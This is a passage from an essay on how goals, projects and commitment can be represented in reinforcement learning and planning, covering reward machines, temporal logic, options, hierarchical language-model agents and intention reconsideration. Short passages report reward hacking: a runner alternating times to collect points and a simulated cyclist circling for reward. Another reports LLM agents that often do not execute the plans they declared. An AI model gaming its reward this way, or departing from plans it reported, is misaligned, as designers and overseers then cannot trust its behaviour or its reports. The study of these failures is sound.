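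A more serious limitation concerns goals about what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning. They call such tasks modal. The woman may similarly want to remain able to play the cello. Even in a year when she doesn't play, she would not sell the instrument or take a job that might damage her hand. For any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies as a modal task does. In the return example, the designer can list every state from which the agent can't get back to the start and penalize each one. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward function matches a modal task in every environment, unless the task's reference to what is possible makes no difference. The designer therefore has to work out the list again whenever the environment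 changes.

### Temporal logic

A designer who wants to reward a pattern over time can describe the pattern in a formula. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to ordinary logic: "next", "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". Here are some goals for the woman:

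| Kind of goal | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | ◇ party | At some time she plays at the party |
| Maintaining | □ owns cello | She owns a cello at all times |
| Repeating | □◇ practice | At every time, there is practice now or still to come |
| Responding | □(request → ◇ practice) | Whenever her teacher asks, she practises then or later |

The repeating formula has no finishing point, so it suits playing the cello better than a persistent goal, which the agent loses once she believes she has achieved it. However, someone who practised one evening a century, forever, would also satisfy the formula. A modeller can require practice every week, but a formula is only true or false of a history, so it ranks a year of careful practice equal to a year of careless practice. This kind of logic also describes only what happens, and cannot express the wish to remain able to play.

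Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. They prove, for example, that temporal logic, long-run average reward and reward machines can each express a task that neither of the others can. The repeating formula shows how this can happen, because the truth of □◇ practice depends only on the distant future, which hardly affects a discounted total. A few of the 17 can express everything that the ones below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm could optimise these few efficiently in general.

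Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, attach rewards to formulas about the past instead, since an agent should earn a reward for what has already happened. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. They also show that "reward the agent for achieving G" can mean rewarding it at every moment when G is true, only the first time, or at most once every k steps. If G is playing the cello, the first version encourages the woman to play without ever stopping, and the second gives her no reason to play again.

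Their main result is an algorithm that turns such rewards into Markov ones. It works backwards from each formula to find what must have been true one step earlier, and attaches to each state a formula that records the part of the past that still matters. Ordinary methods can then find the best policy. Used like this, temporal logic is a compact way to write down a reward function and the memory it needs.

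### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) makes the memory explicit. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and determines the agent's reward at each step. In the paper's main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in the second state, it gets a reward of 1. If it steps on a decoration in either state, the task ends with no reward.

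The robot's location and the machine's state together determine the reward, so the reward is Markov for an agent that can see both. Location alone is not enough, because arriving at the office is rewarded only if the robot has the coffee. For the beginner, a machine with a starting state, a "took up the cello" state and a "took up the piano" state would be enough.

The robot can also learn faster because it has access to the machine. If it wanders into the office without coffee, it can work out what would have happened if the machine had been in its second state, and so learn the way to the office before it has ever found coffee.

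A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. It could give the woman a larger reward after her tenth evening of practice by using a separate state for each evening. But no single machine could reward her for having practised on more evenings than she skipped if there were no limit on how long she might live. A large enough machine could do this for a human lifespan.

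### Goals as programs

People also invent their own goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in one supermarket's car park. To study such goals, they put online participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each of them to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated each of the resulting 98 games by hand into a short program. Every program has a part that describes the play, such as throwing a ball from the rug so that it lands in the bin, and a part that turns the play into a score. Some also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. An interpreter modelled on reward machines runs a program on a record of what a player did and calculates the score.

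The programs reuse a few structures heavily. Of 126 different structures, the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It learned to distinguish the 98 human games from randomly corrupted versions, then searched for a varied set of new programs that scored well by that standard.

One hundred people rated games invented by people and by the model, without knowing which were which. When a model game was of the same broad type as a human one, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of human games on any of seven scales, including fun and creativity. Model games of types that no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and about 1 point lower for fun. The raters did not agree with one another very well, and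 the margin of error allows a gap in human-likeness of up to about 0.7 points even for model games that matched a human type.

The study shows that a program can express many goals with a natural score. But Davidson and colleagues had asked for a score and left out games that were too unclear to translate. They say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and "I want to be a musician" would presumably be just as hard. Even a program that expresses a goal perfectly may not capture the whole purpose. A program could keep a list of parking spaces and give Wild a point for each new one, but it would be the same program whether he wanted the full set or the fun of trying for it, like Nguyen's striving players.

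Engineers write similar programs for robots. *InterEvolve* (2026) divides the reward program for a humanoid robot that handles objects into stages. Each stage has its own reward code, a completion condition and, if necessary, its own memory. A stage can also time out or send the robot back to an earlier stage.

### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho compare these languages using a distinction from linguistics between form and meaning. A goal's form is how the agent represents it, for instance as a list of rewards, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it implies. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, just as a word has none outside a language. Two goals can differ in form while meaning nearly the same, as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" do. The second may still be more useful, because starting to plan a dish is easier than thinking of all the restaurants one could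 avoid.

The distinction between a goal's form and its meaning clarifies the impossibility theorems, which show that some forms are too simple to express certain meanings. But it leaves out how agents respond to their own mistakes. If the meaning of a goal is a ranking of policies, two cellists who rank all policies alike have the same goal, even if only one of them would be embarrassed by a sour note.

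One of Abel and Ho's examples is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she adopts the further goal of beating her time from the day before. Suppose she earns one point for each minute she takes off the previous day's time on a training route. If she gets down from 60 minutes to 50 and stays there, she earns 10 points in total. If she alternates between 60 and 50, she can earn 10 points every second day indefinitely without getting any better. The incentive to alternate goes away only if she also loses points for getting slower.

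Klassen (2016), in a talk on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a similar example from Randløv and Alstrøm. A simulated cyclist was rewarded for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles.

The 1999 paper that Klassen was presenting, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives the general remedy. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, such as the runner's fitness in that state. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

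γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history that starts in s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. All policies start from the same state, so their totals change by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of extra reward, apart from a simple rescaling of the original rewards, could change the best policy in some environment.

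The result lets a modeller separate encouragement from value. In the earlier choice between evenings of coffee and evenings of cello, a γ of 0.8 made coffee worth 5 and the cello about 1.6. No set of potentials could change the woman's choice, however much they rewarded her early progress. But if she values the practice itself at 0.8 an evening for the ten evenings that gave no reward, the cello is worth about 5.2, and she practises. A reward function can therefore represent that she values an activity apart from what it leads to, which belief, choice and time could not do on their own. The same numbers would fit someone who enjoys working overtime, so they do not show that she has a project.

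### Does every agent maximise reward?

Every behaviour maximises some reward function, so finding one that the woman's last two years had maximised would not be much of a discovery. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's trick of rewarding an agent for following its own policy also works for behaviour that depends on the past, provided that the state contains the whole history. For any rule π that assigns an act to each possible history, the reward is 1 when the agent does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that always follows π gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible, and an agent that ever departs from π gets less.

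Skalse and Abate say that if a task is just a policy the designer wants, whether a reward function can express it is "rather trivial". They therefore also require the reward to rank the other policies correctly, as do the theorems of 2021. A reward function could make cello–cello the beginner's best policy, but none could rank both matching policies above both mismatching ones.

Even when a reward function expresses a goal, it may explain nothing about the agent. The modeller works out the reward for following π from π itself, so he has to know what the woman does before he can write the reward down. The reward doesn't help him predict what she will do in a situation that π does not cover, such as a move to a town without a cello teacher. Bowling and colleagues have a related complaint about defining goals by behaviour. If the goal is just the policy, they argue, intelligence can only consist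 of carrying the policy out or writing it in another form.

A defender of reward can reply that every goal language has this problem. A long enough temporal formula or program could list everything the woman did, but nobody concludes from this that temporal logic is empty. The modeller should look for one short reward function that predicts what she does in many situations, including some that he did not use to find the function.

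This is a good reply, because such a search can fail. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. More situations also help the modeller choose between rival reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced uncertainty about the reward. A defender could therefore fit a reward function to the woman's ordinary weeks and test whether it predicts what she does if her friend cancels the party or someone offers her the pill that would give her ten years' skill overnight. If it did, the reward function would explain something about her.

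The beginner shows what such an explanation might look like. Over many weeks, the short reward function that predicts his behaviour is "1 for practising whichever instrument you took up", which requires a record of what he took up. That record plays part of the role of an intention in Bratman's theory, because it carries Monday's decision into Tuesday. A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept this, because the hypothesis allows the state to include memory. But the modeller must also decide how the record can change. If the beginner can change it whenever he likes, he can switch to the piano on Wednesday and back to the cello on Thursday, practise the chosen instrument each day, and collect the full reward without sticking to either.

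## Do agents that plan in layers have projects?

The beginner with two instruments needs something that keeps Monday's choice in force on Tuesday and that he cannot change whenever he likes. Agents that plan in layers may have this. An upper layer chooses a large activity, such as practising the piano, and a lower layer chooses individual acts that fit it. Engineers add layers mostly to make planning and learning faster, but the result looks much like a project and the acts that belong to it.

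### Task networks

A planner uses a hierarchical task network to break large tasks into smaller ones. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, define the network's parts. An action is something the agent can do directly, and it has preconditions and effects. A compound task is anything larger. A method applies to one compound task under stated conditions and lists its subtasks in order. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only actions remain. The task "practise" might have one method for evenings when the woman's teacher has set a piece (tune, play the scale, play the piece) and another for evenings when he hasn't (tune, play the scale, play anything).

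In ordinary planning, the goal is a state, and any sequence of actions that reaches it is a solution. In a task network, an initial task replaces the goal state. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) explains that a sequence of actions is then a solution only if the planner can derive it from that task by applying the methods. The pill that would give the woman ten years' skill overnight achieves the goal state of being able to play in one step, but it is not a solution if her task is to learn the cello and every method for that task involves playing. A task network can therefore require her to gain the skill through her own activity, as fulfilment does. But it would also exclude a good new exercise if nobody had written a method for it.

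Rizzo and colleagues use task networks to choose goals as well as to carry them out. In one of their simulations, a boat looks for survivors of a tsunami and takes them to a base, while waves may knock some of them overboard. The boat keeps its goals in a stack. If it finds a survivor while surveying a coast, it puts the rescue on top of the stack and defers the survey until the rescue is finished. Each goal comes with one test for success and another for whether it has become unachievable, and the boat drops the goal if either is met. An agent gives up Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal under roughly the same two conditions. Deferred goals, like Ferreira's dormant intentions, would distinguish the woman on Saturday morning from her neighbour, but the boat has no way to quietly lose interest in a goal as the neighbour did.

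### Options

A basic task network does not record how much a task is worth. Options add layers to an agent that maximises reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple (I, π, β):

- I is the set of states in which the agent may start the option.
- π is the policy it follows while the option lasts.
- β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

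For the woman, "practise" could start in any state where she is at home in the evening with a working cello. Its policy is to tune the strings if they are flat, then play the scale, then the minuet. Its probability of ending, β, is 0 until she has played the minuet through, and then 1. If β may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, "practise" can also end after an hour. A single act also counts as an option, lasting one step.

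An option's policy can select other options. "Prepare for the party" might select either "practise" or "buy strings" each evening and end on 14 June. A higher-level option, "learn the cello", could have a termination probability β of 0 in every state, so that it never ends. The definition allows this, so an option can represent a project with no finishing point.

An agent's action in a given state depends on the option it is following. With its hand at the same height above a table, a robot may move one way if it is picking up a cup and another way if it is putting one down. If the beginner starts a two-day option called "piano" on Monday, he will practise the piano on Tuesday, even though Tuesday's state does not record which instrument he took up, because the option in progress serves as the record. The option keeps him at the same instrument without giving him any reason to value sticking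 to it.

Options can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms, with a goal in one of the doorways, and calculated how good each cell was as a starting point. When the agent could only plan in single steps, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. When it had an option for walking to each doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. But options cannot raise the highest total reward an agent can achieve, because it could always choose the same acts one at a time.

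### Breaking off an option

Something better may turn up before an option ends. Let Q(s, o) be the total reward the woman can expect if, in state s, she finishes option o and then chooses options in her usual way. Let V(s) be the total she can expect if she chooses afresh in s. Sutton and colleagues prove that if she drops an option and chooses afresh whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s), her expected total never falls, whatever state she starts in, and it rises if there is any chance that she will drop one. The theorem assumes that Q and V are correct, and it doesn't account for the effort of checking them.

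To see why it holds, we can suppose she applies the new rule only to her first option. She does what she would have done anyway until she breaks off, and then she exchanges a prospect worth Q for one worth more. The rule therefore cannot make her worse off during the first option, and the same argument applies to every later option.

Suppose she practises for an hour, each quarter of an hour is worth 2, and there is no discounting. On half the evenings, a friend rings the doorbell after thirty minutes, and talking to him is worth 3 per quarter of an hour. If she always finishes her practice, every evening is worth 8. If she applies the rule, she opens the door when the bell rings, because the rest of her practice is worth 4 and the conversation is worth 6. Those evenings are worth 10, so her average rises to 9.

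She can still stick with her practice under this rule. If the only reward for practising were 8 at the end of the hour, she would compare 8 with 6 and keep practising while the bell rang. She continues exactly as long as the rewards still to come support it, and having already started gives her no extra reason to go on.

Sutton and colleagues give an example in which an agent crosses an open plane using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. An agent that always reaches one landmark before turning to the next takes 600 steps. If it can switch options early, it can cut the corners and arrive in 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best route in single moves. They call this a "nearly free improvement", because comparing a few values at each step takes far less computation than calculating them. In the extreme case, the agent reconsiders at every step and may never follow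 an option for more than one step. The options are still useful to it because they made the values quicker to calculate.

In this framework, then, commitment is useful only because it saves computation. An agent that had correct values and could consult them without any computation would lose nothing by constantly reconsidering. Bratman would agree in part, since he also thinks that settled intentions save a limited agent from having to deliberate. But Betzler thinks the cello gives the woman reason not to weigh some considerations at all. If so, the theorem cannot explain why, because it implies that she should weigh the doorbell like any other consideration.

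According to *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017), options also tend to disappear in the long run when an agent learns them purely to maximise its return, because single acts can do everything they do. One remedy is to penalise the agent for each new decision. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) explains that this favours longer options because they spread the penalty over more steps.

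### Managers and sub-managers

In other layered agents, the upper level sets goals for the lower one and rewards it for reaching them. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton describe such an arrangement in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, with several levels of "managers". Under their principle of reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for doing what it was told, whether or not this serves the level above. If the woman's lower level has the task of getting through the minuet without a mistake, it earns its reward for doing so even after her friend has cancelled the party.

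Reward hiding lets the lower level learn a skill without having to work out what the skill is for. It also breaks the series of answers to Anscombe's question "Why?", because the sub-manager represents no purpose beyond its own task. Only the whole system connects a task, such as practising a scale, to a further purpose, such as learning the cello.

Sutton and colleagues similarly train an option by assigning a number to each state in which it might end. To teach an option to reach one doorway, they assign 1 to that doorway and 0 to the other. They choose these numbers themselves and leave open where an agent's subgoals should come from.

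### Language models that plan in layers

Language models can write their own subgoals. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the model behind a web agent turns an instruction into a list of subgoals, then carries out each one through low-level actions such as clicks and searches.

However, the model may not follow its list. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans for household, programming and web-browsing tasks. Each model then worked in the usual loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, between 12% and 68% of runs contained all the checkable steps of the plan in the right order. The models followed long plans least often. On household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of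 those with six or seven, and none with eight or more.

An agent isn't necessarily at fault for leaving a plan, since by the interruption theorem it should do so when something better turns up. But when Oota and colleagues used programs that enforced the structure of a plan, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. Some of this gain may come from something other than sticking to one plan, because the program that did best on those tasks carries out several candidate plans and selects the most promising result.

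Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trained a model to manage its own subgoals. At each turn, the model chooses whether to keep its current subgoal or switch, writes out the subgoal, old or new, and then chooses an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the model might keep "find a cup" for several turns, then switch to "clean the cup". An agent without explicit subgoals sometimes headed for the cabinet too early.

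During training, HiPER estimates how much better it would be to choose a new subgoal than to continue with the old one:

switching gain = V(state) − V(state, old subgoal)

Training makes switching more likely in situations where the gain is positive and less likely where it is negative. This is the comparison from the interruption theorem, but it uses estimated values and shapes the agent's tendency to switch.

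With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier training method reached 90.8% and 75.2% with the same model. Before training, the model scored 14.1% and 19.5%. Nobody gave HiPER examples of good subgoals. It switched subgoals more and more often early in training, then settled into keeping a subgoal for several turns.

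To isolate the layered format's contribution, Peng and colleagues combined it with other training methods, using a smaller model and the household tasks. One method improved from 68.2% to 81.3%, another from 86.7% to 91.1%, and a third fell slightly, from 71.1% to 69.8%. HiPER scored 95.3%. The rest of its advantage seems to come from how it assigns credit, since it evaluates each subgoal by what happened while that subgoal was active. HiPER decides at every turn whether to switch subgoals, so keeping one does not spare it any decisions, and commitment here helps with learning more than with planning.

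### Reasons

A layered agent can act for one kind of reason. If the woman is following the "practise" option, she is tuning the cello because she is practising. In the same state, she might do something else if she were following another option. Explaining the tuning by the practising has the form of Thompson's naive explanations.

The explanation covers only actions that fall under the option's policy. Betzler's Anna has reason to do many kinds of things for the rainforest, and no list of them would be complete. The woman may likewise have reason to go to a talk by a cellist she admires, but a policy for evenings at home does not cover that. Language models make this limitation less serious. Rizzo and colleagues mention ChatHTN, a planner that queries ChatGPT for a way to break down a task when none of its own methods fits, and such a planner could well suggest the talk.

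But it would suggest the talk as a means. In a reward-based hierarchy, a subgoal matters to the agent as a whole only for the reward it helps bring, so if the agent could get the same reward another way, it would have no reason to miss the subgoal. A designer could reward the playing itself, but that would only give the agent a reason to avoid a sour note, not to be embarrassed by one.

### A change in reward

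Suppose that by February the woman's enthusiasm has faded, so that fifteen minutes of practice is worth 1 instead of 2, while television is worth 1.5. An agent that recalculates its values and applies the interruption rule will stop practising at once. On Betzler's account, a person with a project still has reason to go on, at least if the decline is modest.

A defender of reward can reply that the woman's enthusiasm was never the reward. If she cares about the cello as much as before, a reward function that measured how much she cares would not have changed. This reply is hard to test on a person because nobody can set her reward from outside, but a designer can set an artificial agent's reward.

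The result would then depend on the agent's design. An agent that plans from its reward function abandons the old subgoal as soon as it has the new values. A trained model like HiPER does not use a reward when it acts, so it would go on cleaning cups after the designer had begun to reward something else, until further training changed it. It would persist out of habit, like the rat that keeps running to where the water used to be. The woman, by contrast, notices that practising has become less enjoyable and goes on because of what she values in playing.

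### What the agent notices

A goal can determine what an agent checks. The boat has a record of each action's expected effects and compares them with what happens. When it unloads its passengers and finds fewer than it believed were aboard, it adopts the goal of going back to look for the others. But its designers decided in advance what its states would record. Subgoals in the options framework likewise assign numbers to states that already exist.

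Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's goal determines which situations it treats as alike. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people class different objects together as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. In their main example, someone can walk to the park by any of six routes. If she only wants to get there, she can treat all six as the same, but if she also wants a coffee on the way, she has to separate the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't.

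Like Bowling and colleagues, Amir and colleagues define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories. They call the histories "experiences". Two distributions are equivalent if each is at least as good as the other according to the goal. A "telic state" (not in Setiya's sense of "telic") is a set of distributions that are all equivalent to one another. Each policy produces a distribution of experiences, so an agent can learn by changing its policy until the distribution comes as close as possible to a telic state it prefers.

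Under a fixed reward, adding "get coffee" as a subgoal changes the value of each street corner but not the agent's map of the streets. In this proposal, the new goal changes the map itself. This fits how people's projects affect the distinctions they make. Someone who doesn't play may treat two recordings of the minuet as interchangeable, while the woman distinguishes them by their bowing because it bears on how she wants to play.

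The proposal extends the reward framework without contradicting it. Amir and colleagues treat maximising expected reward as one goal among many, and a reward function also groups policies, since those with the same expected total reward are equivalent. They predict that agents with telic states would learn long sequences of steps faster than ordinary reward-based agents, but report no experiment comparing the two.

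They do show how such an agent could cope when its target moves. A simulated walker takes 30 random steps along a line and prefers to finish near position 2 rather than −2. When the target moves from 2 to 2.5, the walker can no longer reach it with one limited change to its policy. An algorithm then adds an intermediate telic state and ranks it between the walker's starting state and the target. In effect, the walker gets a new subgoal because of limits on what it can learn, and keeps its old preference for the target.

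Treating equally good things as alike can group together things the agent sees as different. If the woman is indifferent between an evening of cello and an evening with a friend, both belong to one telic state under her overall preferences. Amir and colleagues could answer that the grouping depends on the goal she is pursuing, such as playing well, but the modeller would then have to determine which goal that is.

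The definition of equivalence also has a technical problem. To allow for agents that cannot detect tiny differences, they count two distributions as equivalent if the chances of the desired outcome differ by no more than a set amount, such as 0.1. A chance of 0.50 is then equivalent to 0.58, and 0.58 to 0.66, but 0.50 is not equivalent to 0.66, so the distributions do not fall into separate groups. The walker example avoids this by using fixed cut-offs.

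A harder case for the proposal is a beginner who cannot hear that his G is flat. He has wanted to play in tune since his first lesson, so his goal already distinguishes a flat G from one that is in tune. If he learns to hear the difference after a year of practice, his hearing has changed while his goal has stayed the same.

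## When should an agent hold to a project, and when drop it?

A beginner who wants to play in tune may keep that goal for years, and it isn't obvious why he should. By the interruption theorem, an agent that has correct values and can consult them without effort has no reason to commit itself, so any case for commitment must rest on how real agents differ from that one. Real agents need time to think, other people and their own later selves rely on what they do, and their preferences shift when a temptation is close. Some philosophers add that a person who never held to anything would not be governing her own life.

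### Limited time to think

Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that people need intentions partly because they are not "frictionless deliberators". Suppose the woman is walking to her Tuesday lesson when she sees a poster for a string quartet playing that evening. If she stopped to reconsider, she might choose the lesson again and have wasted the time, or choose the concert but gain less from it than she lost by reconsidering. If the concert is better than the lesson by 3 and she would lose 5 by reconsidering, she does best to walk on, although she would have chosen the concert if she had been starting from scratch.

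She can't tell which case she is in without doing much of the thinking she wants to avoid. Bratman answers that people seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits, such as walking past posters but stopping for a call from the hospital. If a habit serves a person's rational desires well enough in the long run, she is reasonable to follow it, even on an evening when reconsidering would have served them better.

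How often an agent should reconsider depends on how fast its world changes. Suppose each check costs c, a better option turns up with probability p at each step, and every step spent on an outdated goal loses L. An agent that checks every k steps pays c/k per step for checking. It takes about k/2 steps to notice a change, which costs it about pLk/2 per step. The total is lowest when

k = √(2c/pL)

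With c = 4, L = 2 and one change in a hundred steps, the agent should check every 20 steps. If changes come four times as often, it should check every 10. (The formula assumes that changes are rare enough for two seldom to fall between checks.)

Simulations support the same conclusion. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a grid world in which a simulated robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the robot has to decide whether to stay with the hole it has chosen. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses a variant of this world to compare agents that differ in how often they reconsider their choice. A cautious agent reconsidered at every time step, a bold agent only after finishing with its current hole, and others at intervals in between. Bold agents did better when the world changed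 slowly, because they didn't waste time reconsidering, but cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

Cariani (2024), in *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents*, finds policies based on the clock too crude, since an agent should respond to changes rather than elapsed time. Cariani returns to a design that Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published in 1988. As in Bratman's theory, intentions filter out conflicting options, but an override lets the agent deliberate about exceptional ones, which it may still reject. The override must take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time.

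Pollack and Ringuette's robot used a simple override, which let a new hole through if it was worth more points than the current one by some set margin. This rule fails if the robot's aim is to reach a certain total as early as possible, because a small hole nearby might get it there sooner. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would solve that problem, but it takes about as much work as deliberating. Cariani proposes comparing only features that the agent can assess at almost no cost. The override lets an alternative through if, for at least one such feature i,

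dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

where dᵢ is how good the option is in that respect and τᵢ is a threshold. Suppose the woman's teacher lives twenty minutes away and her threshold for distance is fifteen minutes. A teacher who lives five minutes nearer doesn't make her reconsider. One who lives next door does, though she may then decide that he plays badly.

The rule is exact and would work for many kinds of task, but it can miss small advantages that add up to a large one. For example, a teacher who is slightly nearer, cheaper and better would pass no threshold. A designer could add a rough total of the advantages as a further feature, if it took little computation. Cariani reports no simulations of the rule and calls for some.

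### Other people and later selves

The pianist who is to accompany the woman in June has to learn the part first. Suppose the effort of learning it is a loss of 3 to the pianist, and playing together would be a gain of 5. Learning the part is then worthwhile only if the woman is more than 60% likely to play. If she would withdraw for any slightly better offer, and such offers come up half the time, the pianist will not begin.

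Unlimited thinking time would not help her here. Once the pianist has learned the part, even an agent that constantly recalculates may play because withdrawing would waste the pianist's effort. But the pianist had to decide months earlier whether to learn it, and needed a reason then to expect her to play. A tendency to keep her plans gives the pianist that reason.

Her later self is in a similar position. In May she may buy strings that suit the minuet and turn down work for 14 June. Both make sense only if she will still be playing. Bratman points out that an intention becomes enmeshed with other plans in this way, so reconsidering it means checking the others too. Coordination therefore also means that reconsidering takes more work.

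### Temptation

Suppose an hour's practice costs the woman 6 in effort on the evening she does it and brings her 10 later in better playing. She gives special weight to the present, so that everything after the present moment counts half. On Monday, both the effort and the benefit of practising on Tuesday are still to come, and the plan is worth

½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = 2

She therefore plans to practise. On Tuesday the effort is in the present, and practising is worth

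−6 + ½ × 10 = −1

She doesn't practise, although she has learned nothing new. She plans to practise on Wednesday instead, and on Wednesday the same thing happens.

The constant discount rate of the standard reward model cannot produce this reversal. If each day's delay halves an outcome's value, and the benefit comes the day after the practice, then practising on Tuesday is worth −1 on Tuesday and −0.5 on Monday, so she would never have planned to do it.

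She could commit herself by promising on Monday to pay a forfeit, worth −2 to her, on any evening she skips. On Tuesday, skipping is then worth −2 and practising −1, so she practises. An intention might get her to practise without the forfeit, because if she doesn't reconsider on Tuesday, she never calculates that practising is worth −1. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be rational.

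### Resolute choice and rule-worship

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), distinguishes three ways an agent can handle a plan, such as a plan to practise, that she will later be tempted to break. A myopic chooser makes the plan and then breaks it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and plans only what she will later be willing to do, so she may plan no practice or arrange a penalty for skipping it. A resolute chooser carries out the plan because she made it, and so gets the benefit of practising without needing a penalty.

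Even on Tuesday, resoluteness can be better than never practising, but skipping only tonight is better still. Suppose ten more evenings follow this one, and she now values practising on each of them at 2. Practising tonight is worth −1, so practising tonight and on all ten is worth −1 + 20 = 19. Never practising is worth 0, while skipping tonight and practising on the other ten is worth 20.

That last figure is open to an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to utilitarians who judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. Smart asked why anyone should keep a useful rule in a case where breaking it would do more good, and called keeping it "rule-worship". The woman can likewise ask why she should practise tonight if one exception would do no harm to the later evenings.

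Bratman replies by restricting his account to defend only people who, out of habit, don't stop to deliberate. If the woman does deliberate and sees that skipping would better satisfy her desires, the habit's usefulness is no reason to ignore that. This avoids rule-worship, but it doesn't help her on an evening when she does compare the options.

McClennen's view has no such restriction. Its defender can say that the agent can't really get the 20, because someone who makes an exception whenever it benefits her will make another on Wednesday, so her real choice is between 19 and 0. This reply is strong when the evenings are all alike, but weaker when tonight is unusual. If an old friend is in town for one night, for instance, an exception for that reason need not lead to others.

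Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is a harder case for resolute choice. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. A resolute chooser forms the intention and then drinks the toxin, even though by the afternoon they already have the money and drinking will only make them ill.

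In later work, Bratman separates the two cases by asking what the agent will think when she looks back. If the woman skips her practice, she will later count the effort and the benefit in full, see that she lost 10 − 6 = 4, and regret it. Nobody who didn't drink the toxin would regret that the next day. Anticipated regret therefore gives her a reason to practise even when she reconsiders, but no reason to drink. We still need an explanation of why her later view of Tuesday should count for more than the view she has on Tuesday.

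Bratman also conjectured in 1992 that the unrestricted view might suit the design of artificial planners better than it suits people. This is plausible because a designer, like the woman on Monday, can choose the policy that does best overall, and need not build an agent that reconsiders it on Tuesday.

### Governing one's own life

Suppose that thinking takes no time or effort, that nobody relies on the woman, and that her preferences don't shift as the evening approaches. She may still have reason to stick with the cello if she can't rank it against the alternatives. Say she could reasonably have taken up painting instead, and she has no common scale on which to compare them. If she chose afresh each month, every choice would be permissible, but after two years she might still be a beginner at both.

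In the essays collected as *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman argues that a person's plans are part of the standpoint from which she directs her life. A plan settles where she stands on questions her values leave open. It could not do this if it lapsed whenever the question came up again, so someone who has reason to govern her own life over time also has some reason to keep her plans.

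This reason has limits, because the woman can govern her life just as well by deciding, on reflection, that the cello was a mistake. Self-governance counts against dropping a project for no reason, but it does not settle how good a reason she needs. It also gives no reason to persist to an agent that does not care about directing its own life. A modeller could reproduce persistence by rewarding the agent for staying with whatever it has begun, as the beginner does with his instrument. The modeller would then be building in the concern with continuity that Bratman set out to explain.

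### People at a crossroads

*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people commit themselves when nobody asks them to and when commitment may leave them worse off. Participants moved a hungry figure around a grid to either of two equally good restaurants, and were told only to use as few steps as possible. The researchers gave the same maps to a simulated planner that maximised expected reward, with some random noise in its choices.

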